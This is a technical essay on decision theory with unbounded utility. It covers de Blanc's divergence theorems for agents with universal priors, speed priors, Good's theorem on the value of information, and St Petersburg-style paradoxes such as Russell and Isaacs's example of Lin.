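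Under this restriction, the agent still gives every environment with finite stakes a positive probability. But it must give zero probability to some hypotheses about chance, such as "this coin is fair and the prizes double without end", because the expected utility within such a hypothesis is already infinite. Universal priors are hard to reconcile with the restriction because they give short programs relatively high probability, and a short program can describe enormous stakes.

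The penalty also makes the agent slow to learn. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing data D is at most its prior probability divided by P(D). If the agent gives prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that 10¹⁰⁰ lives depend on it, that probability can't reach 50% until the agent has seen data whose prior probability was at most 2 in 10¹⁰⁰. That is about as improbable as calling 330 coin tosses correctly in a row. For much larger numbers of lives, nothing the agent could observe in a lifetime would be improbable enough. Christiano objects that people already find it reasonable to believe that 10¹⁰⁰ future lives might depend on present choices, and he asks why the same kind of reasoning shouldn't extend to larger numbers.

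He also thinks a leverage penalty addresses the wrong quantity, because it concerns how much depends on one decision, while his argument concerns the value of whole universes. If a vast population could depend on one choice, an equally vast population could consist of people in ordinary situations making similar choices, and the total stakes would be just as large.

### How large the future might be

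Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* sets out two assumptions that make the size of the future matter a great deal. The first is that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. The second is that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the individual lives in it is at least as great. Someone who holds both and maximises expected value needs beliefs about population size that make this total integrable.

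Christiano doubts that anyone's honest beliefs satisfy such a restriction. He puts the chance that a civilisation could last extraordinarily long on almost no energy at 5% or more, and thinks this would mean over 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives. On those figures, this possibility alone multiplies the expected number of lives by at least 5 × 10⁹⁸. He gives perhaps 20% to a universe far larger than the part we can reach, and perhaps 5% to one in which every set of physical constants occurs somewhere. Each hypothesis increases the number of lives by far more than it lowers the probability, and the hypotheses can be combined. He adds that some universes with populations too large to write out in digits seem only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours. In his view, an agent with these beliefs is already in a St Petersburg situation and can't avoid it by declining to gamble.

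Soares answers that errors limit how long a civilisation can keep computing on almost no energy, so the numbers must stop growing somewhere. He also considers the unreachable parts of the universe irrelevant to action. The second reply can be made precise if utility is a sum over places. The unreachable parts then contribute the same amount whatever the agent does, and the agent could compare two strategies by the expected difference between their results. Wakker mentions a similar criterion from the theory of economic growth as a promising way to handle infinite expectations. Comparing strategies this way doesn't help if the reachable part might be unlimited in size.

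A finite list of hypotheses with finite populations has a finite expectation, however large the populations are. Christiano needs an infinite list whose probabilities don't fall fast enough to keep the expectation finite, and his examples don't prove that there is one. But Soares's physical limit rules out an infinite expectation only if the agent is certain of the limit, or gives the alternatives probabilities that shrink faster than their populations grow. That requires a great deal of confidence in current physics, and Soares presents his replies as guesses. He is also open to the idea that it is a mistake to assign probabilities to whole universes, and that expected utility works only for smaller questions, such as whether the shop has milk.

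### Preferences over the gambles left out

People can say what they would choose if offered a St Petersburg gamble, even if nobody ever faces one. A critic of Kennaway's axioms compares them to a voting system that satisfies the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem only after its designer has excluded the elections in which it fails. The critic gives the pathological games some positive probability and has preferences about them, so a theory that excludes these games omits some of the critic's beliefs and preferences.

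Kennaway answers that his axioms exclude less than Savage's, since they allow every model of Savage's axioms and others too. He treats the excluded games as outside the theory, rather than as having a tiny probability. He says one can always ask "but what if?", even about the consistency of mathematics. A commenter on *introduction to expected value fanaticism* claims that St Petersburg lotteries don't exist in counts of real objects. Kennaway likewise notes that nobody could pay out the prizes, but he admits that this applies equally to infinite games with finite expectations, which he wants to keep. The critic can also grant that no one could pay, because any positive probability that someone could is enough to cause the problem.

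Christiano answers that the preferences themselves remain suspect. Suppose someone's intuitions rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and they then learn that B can never happen. They no longer face an inconsistent choice, but they still have good reason to distrust the intuitions that produced the cycle. Christiano thinks there is similar reason to distrust the intuition that a large enough universe is always worth a small risk. Soares partly agrees, and would want an explanation of why the excluded gambles are ill-conceived, as well as a rule against them.

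Kennaway's claim to exclude less also depends on how one describes the gambles. If the Pasadena game's prizes are in dollars, an agent whose utility for money is bounded can assign the game a finite expected utility. An agent whose utility is linear in dollars can't, and Kennaway's axioms exclude the game.

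## Whether an agent that considers every computable environment can have unbounded utility

Garrabrant's position requires beliefs under which enormous utilities are improbable enough for the sums to converge. A universal prior is a good test of this because nobody chose it to suit a particular utility function. Peter de Blanc proved two theorems on the question. The first, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), covers an agent that sends the environment one number and gets one number back that determines its utility. The second, from 2009, covers an agent that acts forever.

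### What the theorems assume

In the 2009 version, an environment is a function that gives the next percept from the agent's actions so far, without any element of chance. It is computable if some program returns that percept for every sequence of actions. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc then makes three assumptions:

1. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability. It may include uncomputable environments too.
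2. An algorithm can bound these probabilities from below. It returns a number ρ(i) for every program number i, and if program i computes an environment, ρ(i) is positive and no greater than that environment's prior probability.
3. Utility is computably unbounded. For some finite strings of percepts, an algorithm returns a level that utility can't fall below once the agent has received the string, and these levels have no upper limit.

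The second assumption requires only a computable lower bound on the prior's weights. Requiring the prior itself to be computable would exclude universal priors, which do have such a bound. Describing program number i takes at most about 2 log₂ i bits plus a constant, so a universal prior gives the environment that program computes a weight of at least some positive constant divided by i².

The third assumption is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the percepts are 0 and 1, and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever comes. No finite part of an endless run of 1s determines its utility. The theorem still applies, because after 1110 the agent is certain to get a utility of 3, and after a longer run of 1s ending in a 0 it is certain to get more.

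The conclusions hold for every strategy, and they depend on the direction in which utility is unbounded.

| Utility is computably unbounded | Average gain | Average loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| from above | infinite | finite or infinite | plus infinity or undefined |
| from below | finite or infinite | infinite | minus infinity or undefined |
| in both directions | infinite | infinite | undefined |

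According to the abstract of the 2009 paper, expected utility is undefined whenever utility is unbounded, but this is more than the theorem proves. If utility is never negative, for instance, every strategy has an expected utility of plus infinity. The 2007 theorem applies when the absolute value of utility is everywhere at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function. Under that assumption, the sum for expected utility doesn't converge. In the terms used here, expected absolute utility is infinite, and expected utility may be plus infinity, minus infinity or undefined.

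### Programs with enormous outputs

The proof uses a function, B(n), that grows faster than any computable function. To define it, we number all programs 1, 2, 3, … and run each on the input 0. Some never halt, and the others halt and output a whole number. B(n) is the largest output among the first n programs. De Blanc compares these values to the busy beaver numbers that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

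For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose instead that this held for only finitely many n. Then for some constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program finds its number m and outputs f(m) + c. This program is one of the first m, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c, which contradicts the choice of c.

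The next step is to turn each program k into an environment E(k), which runs k and waits for its output b. E(k) then searches for a string of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least b, delivers that string, and repeats some fixed percept forever. The search has to try all strings in parallel, with increasing time limits, because the algorithm that certifies utility may never return an answer for some of them. If k halts, E(k) is a computable environment and gives the agent a utility of at least b, whatever the agent does.

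Finally, compare utilities with probabilities. Let R(n) be the largest value of 1/ρ among the environments built from the first n programs, rounded up. R is computable because ρ is, so B(n) ≥ R(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, let k be the program that outputs B(n). Then

utility in E(k) ≥ B(n) ≥ R(n) ≥ 1/ρ(E(k)) ≥ 1/P(E(k))

and so the probability of E(k) times its utility is at least 1. Since B(n) grows without limit and each environment yields a finite utility, no single environment can account for infinitely many of these cases. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least 1 to the average gain, which makes it infinite.

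The threshold of 1 is arbitrary. Comparing B with 1,000 × R(n) gives infinitely many terms of at least 1,000, and multiplying R by any other computable function works too. An agent therefore can't fix the problem by shrinking all the weights of complicated environments according to a computable rule.

A shorter proof applies Kleene's theorem to the environments directly. For each n, some program finds its own number e, computes ρ(e), and delivers percepts that guarantee a utility of at least n/ρ(e), so its probability times its utility is at least n. If an algorithm can compute how improbable the agent might consider an environment, an environment can use the same algorithm to deliver more than enough utility to compensate.

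The environments in de Blanc's proof ignore the agent's actions, so they cancel when the agent compares two strategies by the expected difference in utility, but other environments do not. Suppose one strategy begins with action a and the other with action b. Each E(k) has a variant that behaves like E(k) only if the first action is a, and another that does so only if it is b. Otherwise, every variant produces the same fixed sequence of percepts. The first strategy has an infinite expected advantage across the "a" variants, and the second has one across the "b" variants, so the expected difference is undefined.

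### Why more data don't help

De Blanc proves his theorem for an agent that has already acted and observed for any finite number of steps. Whatever the agent has seen, some environment produces exactly those percepts and then yields enormous utility. The agent's observations are not evidence against that environment, because they are exactly what it would produce.

In fact the data make each of these environments more probable. If D is the history so far and q is a deterministic environment that fits it, then

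P(q given D) = P(q) / P(D) ≥ P(q)

so the lower bound ρ still holds after the update, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. Storing a million binary percepts may add about a million bits to a program and so divide its weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But this factor is the same for every environment in the series, and the payoffs eventually outgrow any fixed factor.

The result applies only if the agent's history leaves its utility computably unbounded. Suppose utility is the number of 1s the agent receives before the first 0. Once a 0 arrives, utility is fixed, so expected utility is finite from then on. Until then, the agent could still receive any number of 1s, so the result applies however long it has waited.

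Discounting later rewards doesn't restore convergence by itself. In the 2007 version, a single reply can have any amount of utility, so there are no later rewards to discount. If the largest possible reward at each step grows slowly enough, discounting does ensure convergence, but it does so by making total utility bounded.

### The disputed counterexample

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a forum post, proposed a set of beliefs that seemed to meet all the conditions and still give a finite expectation. The possible environments are numbered i = 1, 2, 3, …, and environment i has probability 3/4ⁱ. It answers action k with (2(1 − 1/2ᵏ))ⁱ, which is always below 2ⁱ. Utility is equal to the answer, so it is unbounded. Yet the expected utility of any action is at most

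Σ (3/4ⁱ) × 2ⁱ = 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3

The arithmetic is right, but the list of environments is incomplete. De Blanc requires the agent to consider every computable function that agrees with the observations so far. A commenter gave the example of a function that matches environment 4 on every action the agent has tried and differs from it on every other action. No observation so far distinguishes the two, so an agent that considers environment 4 must also consider this function, which isn't on the list. The poster accepted this and marked the counterexample as a failure. It still illustrates how an agent with fewer hypotheses can have unbounded utility and finite expectations.

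Another commenter in the same discussion suggested dividing each weight by the utility, so that program n gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ/U, where U is the utility of its answer. Like the penalty w(ν)/B(ν) on large stakes, this makes the expectation finite for a given action. An algorithm can calculate the weight of any program that answers by running it and looking at the answer. But if the program never answers, the algorithm never returns a weight, and de Blanc's second assumption requires a number for every program.

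A third commenter thought that this requirement was weird and that people could easily oversell the theorem because of it. The objection has some merit, because without the requirement an agent can consider every computable environment, have unbounded utility and still have finite expectations. But every universal prior satisfies the requirement, so it isn't an arbitrary condition to place on them. An agent that uses the weights 2⁻ⁿ/U has replaced a universal prior with one that depends on its utility function, so it learns slowly about large stakes.

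A reader noticed a small gap in the 2007 proof. De Blanc says that, for every n, the environment built from program n belongs to the agent's hypotheses "by definition". But if program n never halts, that environment never responds to the action in question, so it isn't a hypothesis. The reader wondered whether the agent would also need to give positive probability to such incomplete environments.

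Incomplete environments don't invalidate the theorem, because the proof multiplies probability by utility only for programs that halt. They matter only in the calculation of R(n), where the lower bound might be zero and 1/0 is undefined. Leaving out every program whose bound isn't positive fixes this. An algorithm can check whether a bound is positive because the bounds are rational, and no halting program is left out because those programs always have positive bounds. The theorem is therefore sound, and the 2009 proof needs only the same small repair.

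### Utility that doesn't depend on percepts

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid his conclusion. The first is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. He considers his assumption that utility depends only on percepts philosophically questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorem doesn't apply without this assumption, but he suspects that some version of the argument may still work.

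*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives an informal version in which utility is proportional to the number of happy lives in the world. A program first reproduces all the agent's observations so far, then simulates one long happy life m↑↑↑m times, where the arrows stand for a very fast-growing operation (3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high). A decodable description of m adds slightly more than log₂ m bits to the program, so the program's weight falls slightly faster than 1/m. The number of lives grows so much faster that the expected number would be infinite even if the weight fell as 1/m².

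This version needs no busy beaver numbers, because it uses a specific prior and a utility function that grows quickly. It assumes that the world is the output of a program, that repeated copies of a life all count in full, and that one can separate the program's preparatory calculations from the world it produces. Someone could reject the second assumption and value only distinct lives. But changing what utility is about avoids the problem only if programs can't produce worlds of certifiably unlimited value, and they seem able to do so for most things that people might want without limit.

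### Uncomputable utility

The theorem also doesn't apply to a utility function whose values no algorithm can certify to be arbitrarily high. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If an algorithm could certify that strings had arbitrarily high complexity, a short program could use it to find and output a string that provably needs a program of at least a million bits, which is impossible. De Blanc says that this utility function is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility, though whether the expected utility is finite depends on the prior.

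In his example of a suitable prior, program number i has weight 2⁻ⁱ. If the agent follows a computable strategy, the percepts it gets from environment i have complexity at most about 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of 2⁻ⁱ × (2 log₂ i + constant) is finite, so the claim holds for this prior.

The usual universal prior has weights of 2⁻ᴷ, which shrink much more slowly. If we number programs from shortest to longest, a 20-bit program has a number above a million, so its weight is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the first prior and about 2⁻²⁰ under the usual one.

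Consider the environments that output n ones followed by endless zeros, whatever the agent does. The complexity of both the environment and its percepts is K(n), the complexity of the number n, give or take a constant. Up to a constant factor, these environments alone therefore contribute

Σₙ K(n) × 2^(−K(n))

to expected utility. Tadaki (2008), in *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory*, proved that this sum diverges. Suppose it were finite. Its terms, suitably rescaled, would then be weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. The weights 2^(−K(n)) are universal, so they are at least some fixed fraction of any such weights. This would mean that K(n) never exceeds some constant, which is false because only finitely many numbers have programs below a given length.

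De Blanc's example thus appears to fail for the prior people usually have in mind. Tadaki's theorem also covers more slowly growing functions of complexity, so replacing K by log K wouldn't make the example work.

Some uncomputable utility functions are unbounded and still have finite expected utility, at least when the agent makes one choice among finitely many actions and gets a number in reply. Choose thresholds N₁ < N₂ < N₃ < … so that, whichever action the agent takes, the reply exceeds N_j with probability below 2⁻ʲ. Let utility be the number of thresholds that the reply exceeds. Utility is then unbounded, but expected utility is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under a universal prior, the 2007 theorem implies that no unbounded computable function stays below this utility function. It grows so slowly that it is of little use for valuing lives, years or money in a recognisable way.

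### Fewer hypotheses or bounded utility

De Blanc also suggests that some computable environments may not deserve consideration. One commenter in the forum discussion gave as an example the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. Assigning zero probability to such hypotheses, whose only support is that nobody has ruled them out, would be enough to make the failed counterexample work.

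An agent with unbounded utility can consider infinitely many environments if an algorithm can list them, each one always returns a percept, and the algorithm can also compute a bound on the utility available in each. Dividing each environment's weight by its bound gives a computable prior and finite expected utilities, even if the bounds grow for ever. However, no such list contains every computable environment, because one can always construct another that differs from each one on the list.

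The drawback of excluding environments is that the agent may be in one of them. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. Excluding an environment because it gives too much utility is more worrying than excluding it because it looks contrived. The environments in de Blanc's proof cause trouble because of the utility they give, and a simple program can describe some of them.

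De Blanc thinks that bounded utility may be the simplest approach. Wyeth and Hutter in effect take this approach when they extend AIXI to general utility functions, because they require utility to be continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility as closely as one likes. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded. The function that counts the 1s before the first 0 isn't continuous, because an endless run of 1s has utility zero, but a history that matches it for longer before the first 0 has a higher utility.

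### Penalising computing time

The programs in the busy beaver argument can run for a very long time before they output anything, which suggests a prior that penalises slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed one for a different reason. He objected that the standard universal prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match our intuitive idea of simplicity. His speed prior assumes, as *The New AI* also explains, that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t.

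Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time. The probability of a string x is

S(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

where p runs over the programs that output x, |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. They prove that the strings no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. The penalty doesn't ruin prediction. If a sequence is deterministic and a program can compute it in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with its length.

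These results concern predicting sequences, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, not agents with unbounded utility. But if utility never exceeds the square root of the time needed to compute the percepts, the 1/t bound implies that the probability of a utility above u is at most 1/u², so expected utility is at most 2. If utility can be as large as the computing time, the bound on that probability is only 1/u, which is compatible with an infinite expectation.

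This speed prior doesn't help if utility can grow exponentially with computing time. A program of about 2 log₂ n bits can output n ones and then a zero in at most about n² steps, so the probability of that string is at least on the order of 1/n⁴. Suppose receiving the string guarantees a utility of 2ⁿ, even if no more percepts follow. The string then contributes at least about 2ⁿ/n⁴ to the average gain, and the sum of these contributions over all n is infinite.

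De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply directly to this prior, because the prior violates the theorem's first assumption. Outputting n percepts takes at least n steps, so all histories of length n together have probability at most about 1/n, and endless histories have probability zero. All the probability is missing in the semimeasure sense, so a utility function defined only on endless histories has no expectation until the agent decides how to treat the missing probability. In the example above, a steeper penalty, such as dividing by 2ᵗ instead of t, would make the sum finite for a utility of 2ⁿ. But for any computable penalty, some computable payoff for n ones and a zero grows fast enough to make the sum infinite again.

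## How learning fares when expectations are infinite or undefined

An agent that maximises expected utility and has only finite expectations never has a reason to turn down free information. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. When expectations can be infinite or undefined, an agent may accept a loss to avoid learning something, or give up almost anything for one rough measurement.

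### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one of finitely many actions and can first make an observation. The observation costs nothing and doesn't affect how any action turns out. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a now, and U(a | d) its expected utility once the agent has seen result d and updated by Bayes' rule. Then for every action a,

U(a) = Σ_d P(d) U(a | d) ≤ Σ_d P(d) max_b U(b | d)

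The equality holds because the value of an action now is the average of its values after the possible results. The inequality holds because, after each result, the best action is at least as good as a. The right-hand side is the value of observing first and then choosing, so observing first is at least as good as choosing now. It is strictly better unless one action is best after every result.

In the noisy version of the two-step example, the risky action yields 1 with probability 0.42 and the safe action always yields 0.5. An agent choosing once would take the safe action. If it can first watch someone else try the risky action, it will take the risky action after seeing a 1 and the safe action after seeing a 0, for an expected payoff of 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62. The observation therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.12.

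The equality is the step that needs finite expectations. It groups the terms of the sum that defines U(a) by the result of the observation. Grouping doesn't change the sum if the average gain and the average loss are both finite. If just one is infinite, the equality still holds, but both sides may be infinite, which gives the agent no reason to want the observation or to refuse it. If both the average gain and the average loss are infinite, U(a) doesn't exist, even though U(a | d) may exist for every d.

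### Lin's trip to Long Beach

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a woman called Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She values a gamble with finitely many outcomes at its average payoff. She also respects dominance, so she prefers one option to another if it is sure to be at least as good and might be better.

Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket, A, which pays $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Someone in Long Beach has a ticket, B, with the same terms but a different coin, and offers her B plus $100 in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50. If she goes and swaps, she will have B and an extra $50, which seems better to her than A, so she goes.

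She checks her phone on the doorstep and sees that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss. B pays only $16, so the swap would get her $116. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount of money, so she goes home without swapping, with the same ticket as before and $50 less.

| Strategy | What Lin ends up with | Her ranking before the news | Her ranking after the news |
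|---|---|---|---|
| Go and swap | B + $50 | first | third |
| Stay at home | A | second | first |
| Go and keep A | A − $50 | third | second |

Lin would have changed her mind and refused the swap even if B had paid a trillion dollars, because that is also a finite amount. She could have known before she left that any news about B would make her keep A. She follows her preferences at each point and ends up with the one strategy that is certain to be worse than staying at home.

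The argument doesn't depend on Lin preferring B plus $50 to A. If she doesn't, then A is at least as good as B plus $50, so A plus $50 is better than B, and the same argument works with the tickets swapped.

Good's equality fails here because the difference between the two sides of the swap has no expectation. Giving up A for B and $100 is infinitely bad on average in every group if we group the cases by what B pays, but infinitely good on average in every group if we group the same cases by what A pays.

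### Why no scale of values can hold the gamble

Giving Lin's ticket the value plus infinity doesn't solve the problem, because A and A − $50 would then have the same value, although A is certainly better. Russell and Isaacs argue that it can't help to use any number system that does distinguish an infinite number from the same number minus 50, such as the surreal numbers.

They compare the ticket with things Lin could have for certain. The ticket is worth more than any finite amount, because it dominates every cut-off version of itself, and the average payoffs of those versions have no upper limit.

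Now suppose Lin values something, such as true love, more than every finite amount of money. The ticket is certain to pay a finite amount, so keeping true love dominates giving it up for the ticket. Any sure thing is therefore worth less than the ticket if some finite amount of money is at least as good as that thing, and more than the ticket if it is better than every finite amount.

Even a new outcome couldn't have the same value to Lin as the St Petersburg ticket, so a theory that gives every option a value on the same scale as outcomes can't represent her preferences, whatever kind of numbers it uses. By contrast, a bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to her, and although no coin is worth that amount, someone could mint one.

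### The countable sure-thing principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's loss to her violation of the countable sure-thing principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into countably many mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it must be at least as good overall. If it is also better given at least one event, it must be better overall. With "finitely many" in place of "countably many", the principle is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle under standard background assumptions.

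Lin prefers A given any particular payoff of B, and she prefers B given any particular payoff of A. The principle then implies that she prefers each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

The countable version matters for learning because most observations have no fixed list of possible results. Russell and Isaacs point out that before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of everything they might see.

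Lin might avoid the wasted trip by predicting her own change of mind. But then she will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the owner of B is coming to her house, and she can pay $50 to cancel the visit. If he comes, he will tell her what her own ticket, A, has paid, then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin foresees that she will accept, because A will by then be worth some finite amount and B will be worth more than that plus $100. For now, she prefers A − $50 to B − $100, so she pays to cancel. She could have let him come and refused the swap, keeping both A and the $50.

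She also can't take advice from people who know more. Frank Arntzenius describes a friend who has the same initial beliefs and utilities as the person he advises, then learns something and may only recommend an action. It seems obvious that one should follow his recommendation. If Lin's friend learns what B pays, he will tell her to keep A. But she knows beforehand that he will say this whatever he learns, so she learns nothing about B from hearing it. Either she should have kept A without asking him, or she should ignore him now.

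### Sticking to the plan

Lin would not lose $50 if she decided at the outset to swap and then did so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Russell and Isaacs consider it a way of giving up, because decision theory would then guide Lin in only one special decision.

That objection is weaker against an agent that chooses its whole strategy at the start. But when expectations are finite, such an agent can reconsider as often as it likes, because it will keep arriving at the same plan. Lin, by contrast, has to carry out a swap that she now thinks is terrible. The right plan also depends on when she happened to check her phone. If she had checked it before leaving, she would have planned to stay at home.

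Another reply is that rationality applies only to choices at a single time. On this view, Lin before the trip and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each act rationally and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would also undermine the same argument for Savage's finite principle. Someone who accepts the finite principle because it prevents self-defeating sequences of choices can't use the reply against the countable principle.

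Lin's situation also differs from Eve's with Satan's apple, where every choice was worse than some other. Lin has only three strategies, and no other strategy dominates staying at home.

*On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) gives a version of the argument without a sequence of choices. Someone can take an option, leave it, or commit to taking it only if further information shows that taking it is at least as good. The third possibility should be at least as good as the other two, since it uses more information. In Lin's case, it could be a machine that reads B's result and keeps A if that is at least as good as swapping, given the result. The machine will always keep A, but Lin now thinks that swapping is better, so she would prefer a machine that ignores the result and swaps. She makes only one choice here, so the problem isn't just that her earlier and later selves fail to cooperate.

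### Limitedness

The countable sure-thing principle rules out any gamble that is better than all of its possible outcomes. When only the probabilities of outcomes matter, we can describe such a gamble either as a mixture of its outcomes or as a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so the principle would make the gamble better than itself. Christiano reached the same conclusion by a similar argument.

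Russell and Isaacs call the resulting restriction Limitedness. It forbids any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to a baseline such as staying at home. One prospect is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of the first or the baseline is at least as good as the second for certain. Bounded utility satisfies Limitedness because a difference in utility that keeps doubling eventually passes any bound.

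Limitedness still allows some infinite values. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers the prospect with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. For her, a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium is better than the park for certain, so the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. No assignment of real numbers represents her preferences. But she can't keep doubling the value of a prospect for ever, because neither the chance of the aquarium nor the chance of the park can exceed 1.

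Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that if preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the countable principle for lotteries, each outcome has a sequence of bounded utilities, possibly an infinitely long one. To compare two lotteries, the agent averages the first numbers in the sequences, then averages the second numbers only if the first averages are equal, and so on. Over an endless series of days, an agent may therefore care infinitely more about each day than about the next. It can't care infinitely more about each day than about the one before, because no day would be the most important and there would be no first number to compare.

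None of this accommodates an ordinary desire for longer life without limit. Russell and Isaacs consider Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. He doesn't value any finite lifespan infinitely more than a dollar, so sequences of utilities don't help. They find his preferences quite reasonable, but these generate a St Petersburg gamble and all of Lin's problems. They conclude that they don't know what to think, and they think it reasonable to be suspicious of the countable principle.

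Hayden Wilkinson used learning to argue in favour of such preferences. Suppose a tiny chance of an enormous good can never be better than a certain modest one. Wilkinson argued that uncertainty about something remote, such as life in the ancient Indus Valley, could then make a risky option better than a safe one, even though it would not be better given any particular facts about the valley. Research would be sure to reverse that judgement, whatever it uncovered. Russell replies that if we rule out judgements that information is certain to reverse, and accept that an option with a better distribution of outcomes is better, we also rule out the preferences that Wilkinson defends, because they create St Petersburg gambles.

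Bounded utility avoids both kinds of reversal, but Russell thinks it has strange consequences. Either known facts about the ancient Indus Valley can affect which option is better today, or some part of the world can become so good that no further improvement there could make up for a large loss elsewhere. He leaves the question open, but he thinks it would be unprincipled to keep the finite sure-thing principle and drop the countable one, since the arguments for them are so similar. That seems right about the arguments from regret and advice, but the finite principle has the clear advantage of not conflicting with Methuselah's preferences.

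### When one observation makes the expectation finite

Infinite expectations can also make information extremely valuable. Suppose an agent guesses a number θ and gets utility −(a − θ)², where a is its guess. Its prior is symmetric around 0 and assigns probability 1/t² to θ being more than t away from 0, for every t ≥ 1.

This prior has infinite variance. For k = 0, 1, 2, …, the probability that θ is between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ away from 0 is ¾ × 4⁻ᵏ, and the squared distance is then at least 4ᵏ. Each value of k therefore adds at least ¾ to the average loss from guessing 0, so the expected utility of that guess is minus infinity. The same is true of any other fixed guess, because very distant values of θ are about as far from it as they are from 0.

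Now let the agent observe x = θ + e, where the error e is independent of θ and has mean 0 and variance 1. If it guesses x, its utility is −e² whatever θ is, so its expected utility is −1. Its best guess after seeing x is the mean of its revised beliefs about θ, which gives an expected utility of at least −1.

Good's inequality holds here because there are only losses, and the improvement from observing is infinite. The agent would accept any finite loss of utility to get the observation. This is true even if the instrument has an error variance of a trillion, because guessing its reading is worth minus a trillion, while guessing without it is worth minus infinity. After one reading with error variance 1, a second reading with an independent error of the same variance adds only 0.5, because guessing the average of the two is worth −0.5 instead of −1.

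### Choosing after the data arrive

Statisticians often choose by posterior expectation: they wait for the data, then take the action with the highest expected utility under their revised beliefs. If all prior expectations are finite, this gives the same result as choosing the best strategy at the outset, except perhaps after data that had probability zero. If some are infinite or undefined, the posterior rule can be much more useful than choosing at the outset.

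Suppose the agent first observes a positive integer n, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and then chooses between a utility of 2ⁿ and a utility of 2ⁿ + 1. Before the agent observes n, every strategy has an expected utility of plus infinity, including the one that always takes the smaller amount. Once the agent knows n, both amounts are finite and it takes the larger one.

The posterior rule helps only if the data make the expectations finite. On the doorstep, Lin knew what B paid but still had an infinite expectation for A. De Blanc showed that no finite amount of data can make the expectations finite for an agent with a universal prior and utility that stays computably unbounded.

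Even finite posterior expectations don't guarantee sensible choices. In a version of the two-envelope paradox that John Broome published in 1995, one envelope contains 2ⁿ dollars and the other 2ⁿ⁺¹, with probability ⅓ × (2/3)ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, …. The agent gets one of the two at random, and let's say it values money linearly. If it opens the envelope and finds $1, the other must contain $2. If it finds any larger amount x, the other contains x/2 with probability 3/5 and 2x with probability 2/5, so its expected content is

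3/5 × x/2 + 2/5 × 2x = 1.1x

The agent would therefore pay 5% of x to swap, whatever amount it finds. But it could have swapped for nothing before opening the envelope and received the same money. Looking first and choosing by posterior expectation is therefore certain to leave it worse off than swapping blind. The prior expectation is infinite, since its terms ⅓ × (4/3)ⁿ grow without limit, and this is why choices that look reasonable after every observation, when expectations are finite, can still add up to a bad strategy.

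### How little "maximise" rules out in advance

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent's first percept is a free St Petersburg ticket, with prizes in utility. Otherwise it faces an ordinary choice between a utility of 10 and a utility of 0. If the agent would keep the ticket, its expected utility is infinite whichever option it would take in the ordinary choice, so both options are optimal. An agent told to maximise expected utility is therefore free to take 0 instead of 10 in 999,999 cases out of a million.

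Suppose there are finitely many possible first percepts, one of them leads to an expected utility of plus infinity, and none leads to minus infinity. Then every strategy that keeps the infinite branch is optimal. If there are infinitely many percepts, the agent also has to check that the losses on the other branches don't add up to minus infinity. If a branch worth minus infinity is unavoidable, no branch is worth plus infinity, and the gains elsewhere are finite on average, then every strategy is worth minus infinity and is therefore optimal.

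One could also require the agent to choose by expected utility after each percept. It would then take the 10 if it didn't get a ticket. But this requirement doesn't affect choices the agent makes before the percept arrives. If it can throw away 50 units of utility at the start without affecting its chance of a ticket, doing so is still optimal. Making an ordinary observation beforehand is also optimal, whether the observation is useful or a waste of effort.

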